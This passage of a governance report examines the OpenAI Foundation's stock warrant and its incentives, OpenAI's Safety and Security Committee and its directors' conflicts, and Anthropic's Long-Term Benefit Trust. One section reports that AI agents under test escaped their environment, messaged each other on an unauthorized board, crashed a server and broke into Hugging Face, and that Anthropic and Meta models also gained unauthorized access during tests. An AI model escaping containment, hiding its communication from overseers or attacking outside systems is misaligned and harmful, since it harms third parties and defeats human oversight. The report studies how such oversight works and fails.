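Slow spending also prolongs the Foundation's exposure. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to meet even its first commitment, and if it sold shares only to pay for grants, it would hold nearly all of its OpenAI stock throughout.

### What is known about the warrant

A warrant works much like the stock options that many technology companies give employees. It lets the holder buy shares at a price set in advance, called the strike price.

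OpenAI has published only a short description of the Foundation's warrant. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity", with the amount depending on how far the price then exceeds the set price. Taylor's announcement refers to a "valuation milestone", but the fuller description uses the share price, and the two can rise by different amounts. When OpenAI raised $122 billion, the new money added that amount to its valuation but did not by itself make existing shares worth more.

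A tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Starting from a valuation of $500 billion, it would make OpenAI worth $5 trillion, or more if the company issued new shares along the way. If $730 billion is the right figure for early 2026, the share price had already risen by as much as 46% in a few months, and growth of about 14% a year from then on would complete the tenfold rise.

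OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the exact strike price, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much the Foundation would gain from a rise in OpenAI's share price. Listed companies usually publish such terms. The chipmaker AMD, for example, gave OpenAI a warrant in the same month and published the contract. *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) covers 160 million shares at one cent each, which is enough information to calculate OpenAI's gain from a rise in AMD's share price.

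A stock market listing would probably reveal the warrant's terms, since companies that sell shares to the public normally describe their outstanding warrants. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI had submitted a listing document to the US securities regulator in June, but confidentially. The trial of Musk's lawsuit produced detailed testimony about the nonprofit's finances, but news reports of it covered the 2023 deal and the size of the stake. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 include a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability". That figure combines two items, and the warrant may not be the Foundation's.

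Besides the $140.2 billion in stock, the Foundation's tax filing lists $26.8 billion in "rights" to OpenAI shares, which are not part of the 26%. These rights are most likely the warrant, and 凤凰网 describes the Foundation's holdings as including warrants. If so, the filing gives some indication of the number of shares involved.

A right to buy a share cannot be worth more than the share itself. The Foundation's rights are worth 19% as much as its stock, so they must cover at least 19% as many shares as it already owns, provided the filing values both on a consistent basis.

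The warrant probably covers well over the minimum of 19% as many shares as the Foundation owns, because a right that pays nothing until the share price has risen tenfold should be worth much less than a share. The Black–Scholes formula, the standard method for pricing options, gives a rough estimate, assuming a 4% interest rate and a given annual volatility in the share price. With volatility of 60%, each right is worth about half a share, and the warrant would cover nearly 40% as many shares as the Foundation owns. With volatility of 40%, each right is worth about a fifth of a share, and the figure is about 90%. Nobody can observe the volatility of a company that is not publicly traded, and the filing's valuation may be based on another method, so only the 19% minimum deserves much confidence.

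On the same assumptions, the warrant adds between a quarter and a third to the Foundation's exposure to the share price. At the end of 2025, a 2% fall in the share price would have reduced the value of its stock by about $2.8 billion and the value of the warrant by another $0.7 billion to $1 billion.

### How the payoff works

The simplest reading of OpenAI's description gives the warrant this value when it expires:

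**Payoff = N × max(S − K, 0)**

N is the number of shares the warrant covers. S is the share price on the expiry date, in October 2040. K is the strike price, which appears to be about ten times the October 2025 share price. The expression max(S − K, 0) means the larger of S − K and zero, so the payoff is never negative.

For example, suppose the October 2025 share price is $1, so K is $10, and the warrant covers 20 shares. If the price in 2040 is $9, the warrant pays nothing. If it is $12, the Foundation can buy 20 shares worth $12 each for $10 each, a gain of $40. If it is $20, the gain is $200. The payoff at $20 is five times the payoff at $12, although the share price is only two-thirds higher.

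An ordinary warrant covers a fixed number of shares, but the Foundation will receive "more equity" at a higher share price. This is probably because it will give up some of the shares to cover the strike price instead of paying cash. The higher the share price, the fewer shares it has to give up. In the example, which implies 20 shares and a $10 strike price, the Foundation would keep 10 shares, worth $200, at a share price of $20. At $40, it would keep 15 shares, worth $600.

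### A steady plan and a risky plan

A payoff of this shape can make a risky strategy attractive even when it is worse on average for ordinary stockholders. Suppose the Foundation owns 100 shares at $1 each and OpenAI must choose between two plans. Under the steady plan, the share price will certainly be $5 in 2040. Under the risky plan, it has a 20% chance of being $20 and an 80% chance of still being $1. The risky plan's average price is 0.2 × $20 + 0.8 × $1 = $4.80, so an ordinary stockholder who cares only about the average prefers the steady plan.

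The warrant pays nothing under the steady plan, because $5 is below the $10 strike. Under the risky plan, it has a 20% chance of paying $10 per share, which is worth $2 on average.

| What the Foundation holds | Steady plan | Risky plan (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 shares | $500 | $480 |
| 100 shares and a warrant on 10 more | $500 | $500 |
| 100 shares and a warrant on 20 more | $500 | $520 |

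In this example, the Foundation gains more on average from the risky plan if its warrant covers more than a tenth as many shares as it owns. The tax filing implies that the actual figure is at least 19%, so the Foundation's real holding is above that threshold if the rights listed in the filing are the warrant.

The undisclosed terms could make the effect stronger. OpenAI's description would also loosely fit a warrant that becomes usable after a tenfold price rise but lets the Foundation buy the shares for almost nothing, as AMD's contract does for OpenAI. Each share covered would then pay $20 in the good outcome instead of $10, and a warrant on only 5% as many shares would be enough to reverse the choice. The payoff would also jump at the threshold, from nothing at a share price of $9.99 to almost the full value of every share covered at $10.01.

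### How far the example carries over

The reversal depends on where the two plans end up in relation to the $10 strike. Suppose the steady plan leads to $15 a share for certain, while the risky plan leads to $11 or $18 with equal chances, an average of $14.50. Every outcome is now above the strike. The warrant pays $5 per share under the steady plan and an average of $4.50 under the risky one, so the steady plan is worth more to the foundation on both its warrant and its stock. The warrant still raises the amount of money that depends on the decision, but it no longer rewards risk for its own sake. It also doesn't reward risk if neither plan can reach $10, because it is then worth nothing either way. The distortion is greatest when the company is on course to do well but fall short of the strike, and a long shot could carry it past.

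The Foundation also has more to lose from a disaster than the example suggests. If the risky plan's bad outcome is that the company collapses and its shares become worthless, the average price falls to $4, and the warrant would have to cover more than half as many shares as the Foundation owns to make up the difference. Some of the Black–Scholes estimates are above that threshold and others are below it. The Foundation's ordinary stock therefore discourages the most reckless gambles, but only to the extent that they endanger the company itself.

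The argument also assumes that the Foundation cares only about averages. With its actual $130 billion of stock and a warrant on 20% as many shares, the steady plan would leave it with $650 billion. The risky plan would leave it with an 80% chance of $130 billion and a 20% chance of about $2.9 trillion. Few charities would take that gamble, especially if, like the Foundation, they had only recently become able to give away $1 billion a year. The last trillion dollars would surely do less good than the first hundred billion, and a board that believed this would choose the steady plan even though its average is slightly lower. This objection seems stronger than the others, but it is weaker when a decision shifts the odds by only a percentage point or two.

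The warrant's single distant date weakens the Foundation's motive to seek quick gains. If OpenAI rushed out a model in 2027 and its share price jumped, the Foundation would gain nothing from the warrant unless some of that rise lasted until 2040. A three-month delay for more testing is unlikely to change the company's value 13 years later, unless investors are right that a short lead in AI can become permanent. An executive who can cash in options after a year or two has a much more immediate reason to hurry.

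But the Foundation can see the warrant's value change before 2040. It reported $26.8 billion in rights on its first tax filing after the restructuring, and it will presumably report a new figure each year. Options tend to become more valuable when a company's prospects become more uncertain, even if its expected share price stays the same. A director who judged the Foundation's progress by its reported assets would therefore see some of the benefit of a riskier strategy within a year.

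### Whose incentives the link aligns

OpenAI presents the stake as an advantage of the new structure. It says that ordinary equity works by "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth", and that the warrant links the Foundation's resources to the value the company creates over time. Taylor says that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the nonprofit will have for its philanthropic work. At an OpenAI event shortly after the restructuring, Joshua Achiam, who worked at the company, defended the change on the grounds that "great things can start happening much sooner."

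This is convincing as an argument about money for charity. The nonprofit's assets grew in a single year from $14 million to the largest of any US charity. Even Not For Private Gain, which regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, counts the endowment as a real benefit.

Critics reply that the Foundation could have had more. The warrant partly addresses this objection by restoring some, but not most, of what the nonprofit gave up in the outcomes where OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable. If OpenAI's share price rose twentyfold by 2040, making the company worth $10 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $2.6 trillion, and the warrant would add between $0.5 trillion and $1.2 trillion on the Black–Scholes estimates. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit's claim on $10 trillion would have been a little under $6 trillion, even with 15 years of 20% growth in the caps. That comparison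 is rough, since investors might never have funded such a company under the old terms.

The claim about incentives is weaker. The stock aligns the Foundation with the other stockholders, since they all gain when the share price rises, but it gives those stockholders no new reason to care about the mission. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that nonprofit advocates worry about the precedent for a new form of corporate philanthropy, in which a charity's capacity to give depends on the commercial success of the company it controls. If a nonprofit is in charge so that it will sometimes put safety ahead of growth, giving it a financial interest in growth is poorly suited to that purpose.

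Still, the nonprofit's old claim was worse in one respect, because it rewarded a gamble on enormous profits over a reliable moderate success. Ordinary stock removes that reward, since 26% of a certain $200 billion is worth the same on average as 26% of a 50% chance of $400 billion. The warrant partly restores it. OpenAI could have avoided rewarding long shots by replacing the warrant with ordinary stock worth the same $26.8 billion, which would have raised the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 31% at the end of 2025.

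OpenAI's defense is also hard to reconcile with its own charter, which requires directors to disregard stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. If directors follow that rule, the stake gives them no incentive when deciding whether to release a dangerous model, and the benefits of aligned incentives are limited to ordinary business decisions. If they follow it imperfectly, the stake gives them an incentive to release the model. The strength of that incentive is harder for outsiders to judge because OpenAI has not published the size of the warrant.

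## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its directors' other interests

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 after it agreed to about 20 conditions. Several are meant to prevent financial interests, including the Foundation's own, from influencing safety decisions. California's conditions are in a signed memorandum that neither side can end alone and that a San Francisco court can enforce. Delaware's are nearly the same. The conditions give the OpenAI Foundation considerable formal power over the company, but how that power works in practice depends largely on contracts that OpenAI has not published and on the Foundation's directors, most of whom also govern the company.

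### Control of the company's board

The Foundation has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors as long as it holds its Class N stock. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new stock with voting rights over directors. Before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or a weakening of its Class N rights, it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice. The attorney general can then hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum leaves the Foundation's board free to give up the Class N stock.

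Investors kept some power over the company's directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI Group's stockholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share had one vote, the October 2025 holdings would have made it difficult to dismiss a director without the Foundation. Microsoft owned 27% of the stock and the remaining investors and employees owned 47%, so a two-thirds vote would have required Microsoft's shares and about 84% of those held by the other investors and employees.

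Investors would struggle to remove a director who kept arguing for delays, and if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Investors have no vote on the Foundation's board, so they cannot remove an SSC member who sits only on that board.

### The committee's powers

OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of its first four members, according to OpenAI (2024), but left that September. The committee's current authority comes from a written consent that the board adopted that month. The California memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

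This approval right may matter more than the better-known power to halt a release. It extends to how OpenAI develops its models, so the company might need the committee's agreement to restart a risky internal test. That depends on what counts as "safety and security" under the contract. The California attorney general is entitled to a copy, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the written consent.

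The mission-only rule has the same uncertain boundary. It clearly covers a decision to release a model that might help someone build a weapon. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission. Announcing a launch date before the safety tests are finished is harder to classify. The company could treat the announcement as an ordinary marketing decision, but announcing early would make a later delay more embarrassing and expensive.

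The committee's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but may observe all of its board and committee meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly receive. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was already chair when OpenAI restructured. He does not have a company director's responsibility for OpenAI Group's profits, but as a director of the Foundation he shares responsibility for a stake worth about $200 billion.

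The company must also supply staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the SSC has no dedicated staff, as public evidence suggests, the Foundation could insist on some. Its leaders may not see this as a priority. At the Musk trial in May 2026, Bret Taylor said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about safety researchers, but his description leaves out the SSC, which can overrule the company.

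### Whether lost grants count as harm to the mission

The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation is a stockholder, but it must spend its money on the mission. If delaying a model would reduce the value of the Foundation's stake by $4 billion, it is unclear whether an SSC member may count the resulting loss of grants as a harm to the mission.

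On a strict reading, the member may not consider the grants the Foundation would lose. The rule has no exception for stockholders that are charities, and a fall in the value of the Foundation's shares is a financial loss to a stockholder. The rule's purpose supports this reading. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Attorney General Kathy Jennings wanted OpenAI's safety mission to come first, "not to be diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC". The Foundation gains roughly a quarter of every dollar added to the company's value, so if lost grants counted, a director could present almost any commercial argument for a release as a charitable one.

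On a permissive reading, the member may consider the grants because they are part of the mission. Using the proceeds of AI to cure diseases is arguably one way to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and grants for AI resilience pay for safety work directly. The member would value the Foundation's wealth only as a means to these ends. Under the memorandum, Foundation directors owe duties to the Foundation as well as to its mission, which lends this reading some support.

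OpenAI often describes commercial success as good for the mission, and Taylor said the new structure ensures that the two "advance together". But that statement is about the structure in general and does not commit OpenAI to the permissive reading when it makes safety decisions.

The strict reading seems better, because a ban on considering stockholders' money would achieve little if it did not apply to one of the two largest stockholders. Directors could still consider many other things, including how much users would benefit from the model, whether a delay would help a less careful competitor, and whether a very long delay would bankrupt the company, since the Foundation would then lose its influence over how AGI is developed. Some of these considerations favor the decision stockholders would want, so even a director who followed the rule perfectly might often agree with stockholders.

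For most releases, the choice between the two readings should matter little, because a $4 billion loss would barely affect the grants that the Foundation plans to make. It would matter much more if OpenAI had to keep its promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. That promise is in the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles that the memorandum requires the company to publish, and keeping it could wipe out much of the value of the Foundation's stake. Directors could weigh the loss of perhaps $100 billion in future grants against keeping the promise on the permissive reading, but on the strict reading they would have to ignore that loss if the decision counted as a safety matter. The promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to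 bind the company legally.

No court appears to have ruled on which reading is right. The attorneys general could bring a case, but they would need to know what the committee's members had considered. Not For Private Gain therefore asked the attorneys general to require written records made at the time of each important safety decision.

Records would help less with influences that directors don't notice in themselves. *Not For Private Gain* also raises the concern that the Foundation's warrant could bias the SSC toward speed. The mission-only rule prohibits acting on that incentive, but the incentive remains because the Foundation still has the warrant.

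### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so when they consider replacing the company's directors, they are considering replacing themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of these directors were loyal primarily to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them would mean almost nothing. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the overlap "does not speak to independent decision-making".

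OpenAI says that it shares directors to avoid "fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. Shared directors also hear about the company's plans early. A separate nonprofit board could easily be as poorly informed as the former directors who testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. But Kolter's role suggests that a Foundation director can get this information without a vote on the company's board.

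The memorandum's other remedy is annual training to ensure that directors who serve on both boards understand that "their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company executive helps teach the directors when to put the company's financial interests aside.

The restructuring agreements also required the Foundation to have, by late October 2026, a second director who served only on its board. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher on aligning AI systems with human interests, to its board and to the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group.

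The appointment satisfies Delaware's condition, which called for two such directors, including the SSC's chair. California's wording is stricter because it calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair, and Christiano was not a director when the parties signed the memorandum in October 2025. Read literally, the memorandum required someone already on the Foundation's board to serve only there. OpenAI had described the same plan on its website, saying that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving exclusively on that board.

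*OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of OpenAI, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. Moving an existing director off the company's board instead would have reduced the number of people on both boards only from nine to eight.

Christiano, who joined the SSC, is openly worried about AI. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. These figures cover AI development as a whole, not the risk from any one OpenAI release. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism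 of OpenAI's safety practices.

Former employees own some of OpenAI's stock. Neither Christiano nor the Foundation addressed, in announcing the appointment, whether Christiano has any.

### Customers, investments and pay

The California memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, which rules out only Altman, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest. As of June 2026, OpenAI described all the Foundation's directors except Altman as independent.

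A month later, two more directors with commercial ties joined both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) connected their appointment to a possible stock market listing in 2027. In September, Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, all of whom sit on both boards.

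| Director | Outside interest |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners, a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
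| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

If all six interests were disqualifying, only three of OpenAI's nine directors would be independent, and the company would breach the memorandum. If none were disqualifying, eight directors would be independent.

By the New York Stock Exchange's standard for independence, Taylor's and D'Angelo's companies deserve more scrutiny than Vince's. The exchange generally does not treat a company's director as independent if the director works for a business whose payments to or from the company exceed $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater. A large bank could spend many millions of dollars on OpenAI's products and stay below 2%, but a young company that builds its main product on OpenAI's models might exceed it.

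It is also not obvious which decision each interest favors. Sierra and Quora would probably benefit from getting a better model sooner, unless they could easily switch to a competitor's. Banks might want better models too, but they are obvious targets for hackers. If OpenAI were about to release a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, the head of a bank could have a strong business reason to ask for more testing. Ogunlesi's interest is mainly in the demand for data centers, which a delay of a few weeks would hardly change.

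D'Angelo's interest bears most directly on safety decisions because he was one of the SSC's first members. Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board, are not among the six.

The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies, along with separate committees on audit and risk, compensation, and nominations. Only independent directors may sit on these committees. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees existed, and OpenAI had not published the details of its conflict policy. Outsiders therefore do not know whether D'Angelo, for example, would have to sit out a vote on a model that Poe was waiting to offer.

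OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it pays its outside directors in cash or in stock. The restructuring agreements allow either and have no equivalent of the 2019 rules on directors' financial stakes. The memorandum's independence test could exclude a director with a lot of stock, but only if the board decided that the stock might compromise that director's judgment.

If OpenAI pays directors in stock, each has a personal stake in its share price. For a director with $500,000 of stock, a delay that reduced the price by 2% would cost $10,000, which seems too little to affect a decision about a dangerous model. But if the price rose tenfold, the stock would be worth $5 million, which gives the director a much stronger reason to care about the company's long-term growth. Cash pay would avoid this problem, although a well-paid director might still want to keep the job.

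More information about directors' pay may come out. US charities report on their annual tax form what their directors received from the charity and from related organizations, and the Foundation has now filed its form for 2025. The New York Times report on the filing, as quoted by Slashdot, covers the Foundation's assets and grants but not directors' pay. OpenAI would also normally have to disclose what it pays each director if it listed on a stock market.

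### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial on May 12, 2026. He said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and on many other occasions had held up a model by asking for more information before its final review. He also said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This testimony weakens an objection critics made when OpenAI restructured. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company. Making the company wait is a modest example of that kind of influence. The informal delays may be stronger evidence, because they suggest that the committee's questions were more than a formality.

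OpenAI was a defendant in the case, so it benefited from testimony that the nonprofit was in control, but Kolter was under oath and had direct knowledge, which makes the basic facts credible. The public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The absence of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for short delays that did the company little harm.

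The two cases also provide no information about delays that the committee considered but decided not to request. If a financial interest influenced its members, it most likely affected those decisions. Comparing flagship models with minor ones could help detect this. If the committee regularly delayed minor models but never a flagship, it would appear to be avoiding expensive decisions, especially if the flagships were more dangerous. OpenAI would have to publish the list of delays before anyone could make that comparison.

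### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident tested whether the Safety and Security Committee could oversee dangerous work inside the company that did not involve a decision to release a model.

Not For Private Gain's timeline includes several chances to stop the tests. The agents began communicating on an unauthorized message board on May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later after fixing the problem. After the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

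Resuming testing on July 7 seems like the kind of decision that needs the committee's approval. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC was involved, or whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said afterward that the SSC would oversee its investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by September 10, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch report.

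If nobody told the committee, the main problem was its lack of information, and a committee with no financial interest would have failed in the same way. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, its judgment is in question. Its members may have been concerned about the company's value, or they may have trusted the engineers' assurance that they had fixed the problem. OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' messages in May without understanding their significance, so a part-time director could easily have missed their significance too.

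Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, though those incidents were less serious. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board are not supposed to own its stock, so this kind of incident can happen without an institutional stake. Three companies are too few to tell whether such a stake makes these incidents more likely.

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". It cites state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances, and its opening allegations refer to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI". The case could still produce internal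 documents that show what the committee knew.

OpenAI's next actions are also hard to interpret. In August, it paused a significant part of its work on Astra, its next flagship model, because it had determined that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. The pause presumably cost money, so it counts against the idea that OpenAI always puts growth first. OpenAI released Astra in early September. It had promised to update its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, before any model reached the critical level. Not For Private Gain found in early September that OpenAI had not yet made the update.

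The SSC has the final say on releases, so it presumably allowed this one. Its members may have concluded that the new safeguards were good enough, feared that a longer delay would help a competitor, or been reluctant to hold back an important product in the year before a possible stock market listing. All three explanations fit what is publicly known, and there is no direct evidence for the last one. Showing that money influenced the decision would require more specific evidence, such as minutes in which members discussed the share price or test results that should have led any careful committee to wait.

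### The annual report

The restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The first was due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not published one by early September, and none appears to have been published by early December. The memorandum sets no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year, but the more natural reading is that the report is late.

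Delaware law does not require PBCs to report publicly on their missions, so the public is entitled to such a report only because of the agreements, which say little about what it must contain. Ebrahim (2026) notes that a PBC's board decides what to report. In this case, the board's nine members would be reporting on how well they had overseen themselves.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to report when the SSC had delayed or halted a model, what staff the committee had, and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack. It also asked which directors the company considers independent and by what standard. OpenAI could satisfy the memorandum's wording with a report that answers none of these questions.

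## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: trustees who hold no stock

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one share in the company, which lets it elect most of Anthropic's directors but gives it no right to any of the company's money. The trust therefore has no financial stake in Anthropic's valuation, whereas a 2% fall in OpenAI's share price costs the OpenAI Foundation about $4 billion. Money can still influence the directors whom the trustees elect, and the people who can apparently overrule the trustees own a great deal of Anthropic's stock.

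### One share and five trustees

The LTBT is a Delaware purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had been Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained the design when it was new in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In their account, trustees must use their powers to make sure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Trustees hold no stock, but they are not supposed to ignore the stockholders. OpenAI's mission-only rule is stricter on this point.

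The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and Anthropic (2026) says they consult the company when they do. Investors have no say in the choice, which removes one source of pressure on trustees. But Anthropic's managers can give their views on who will oversee them, and a trustee who fell out with the others could lose the seat within a year.

Four of the trust's seats were filled when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in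 AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of these four made a career in AI safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good-governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems fair. Trustees with no stock have no financial reason to accept a weak safety case, but they may still need Anthropic's own staff to identify it as weak.

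The trust holds the only share of Class T stock. (There were 1,000 shares until September 17, 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one.) According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling stock to the public, the share generally lets the trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The share has no vote on the other matters that go to stockholders, and it has no expiration date.

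### A majority with an empty chair

Anthropic phased in the trust's power over several years. The company said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would choose a growing portion of the board, eventually a majority. The trust reached a majority in 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to Board of Directors* lists seven directors at that time, four of them chosen by the trust.

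The majority did not last. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The board then looked like this:

| Who elected the directors | Seats | Directors in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Investors with voting preferred stock | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
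| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Narasimhan, one vacancy |

With three directors on each side, the board could have tied. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. Because the trustees had not filled the seat, there were about five months when their directors could have been outvoted on a release even if they had all agreed to delay it.

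Anthropic's new charter for its stock market listing keeps the trust's majority, but *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the charter adds approval requirements for one of the trust's seats. If someone outside the trust must give that approval, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors and need another party's agreement to choose a majority.

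### What the trustees may own

Anthropic says in its filing that it intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". Lichtenberg describes a narrower rule, that trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as exhibit 99.1, nonetheless has a clause about shares that trustees own. Sharma reports that the agreement excludes such shares from the calculation of whether an investor is large enough to sue.

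The two provisions can be reconciled. In ordinary trust law, a trust cannot own property itself, so its trustees are the legal owners. "Trustee-owned shares" may therefore refer mainly to the Class T share, which the trustees own on the trust's behalf and not for themselves. The clause could also be a precaution against a trustee who inherits Anthropic stock or has not yet sold an old holding. Under either reading, the clause does not permit trustees to build up a stake.

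The word "directly" matters more, because a ban on direct holdings would not cover indirect stakes held through funds. Funds that track the stock market tend to buy shares in large listed companies, so anyone with a retirement account may end up owning a little of Anthropic. Many people already have some exposure, since Amazon and Google both own Anthropic stock and most broad American stock funds own Amazon and Google.

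A rule against trustees holding Anthropic stock probably doesn't need to cover funds that own a little of it. Suppose a trustee has $2 million in a fund that keeps 2% of its money in Anthropic, an indirect holding of $40,000. If delaying a model cut Anthropic's share price by 2%, the trustee would lose $800. The other $1.96 million is spread over companies that a serious AI accident might damage, so even a trustee who thought only about this investment would have good reason to be careful.

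Financial interests through relatives and employers are harder to dismiss. A ban on a trustee's own holdings would not by itself cover a spouse's shares, though stock exchanges consider close relatives when they define an independent director. Shah, Fontaine and Stubbs all work for nonprofit institutions, and Anthropic describes Bernanke as a fellow of another, the Brookings Institution. Such institutions depend on donations, and Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund will make grants to philanthropic organizations. A $20 million grant would matter far more to the head of a think tank than $800 in a retirement account, but a rule about stock would not cover it. There is no sign that any trustee's employer has received or asked for such a grant.

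### What the trustees may earn

A trustee can take a fee and still be financially disinterested if the fee does not depend on Anthropic's success. This matters more than the fee's size. A hypothetical flat fee of $200,000 a year is worth the same whether Anthropic releases its next model in March or in June. It would still give a trustee a reason to want another term, which the other trustees decide on every year after consulting the company. Neither *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) nor KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, mentions what trustees are paid.

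A former trustee's move to a job at Anthropic raises a more serious question than the fee. In January 2026 the trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. In August, Kahn reports, Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Technology companies usually pay executives largely in stock. If Anthropic did so, then within about seven months Cuéllar went from being barred from holding the company's stock to having a substantial stake in it.

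Cuéllar gave up the seat on taking the job, so nothing in Kahn's account suggests a breach of the rule on stock. Anthropic may have wanted someone with a long career in law and international affairs, and the possibility of a job may have had no effect on anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But if a seat on the trust can lead to an executive job, a future trustee who might want one has a reason to stay on good terms with the managers who would offer it. That reason is stronger when Anthropic's stock is worth more, and a rule that applies only while someone is a trustee does not remove it.

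### Whether disinterest reaches the directors

Trustees elect directors, who oversee the company. In its filing, Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested" but does not use the phrase for the directors they elect. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of the directors the trust does not elect, are founders with very large holdings.

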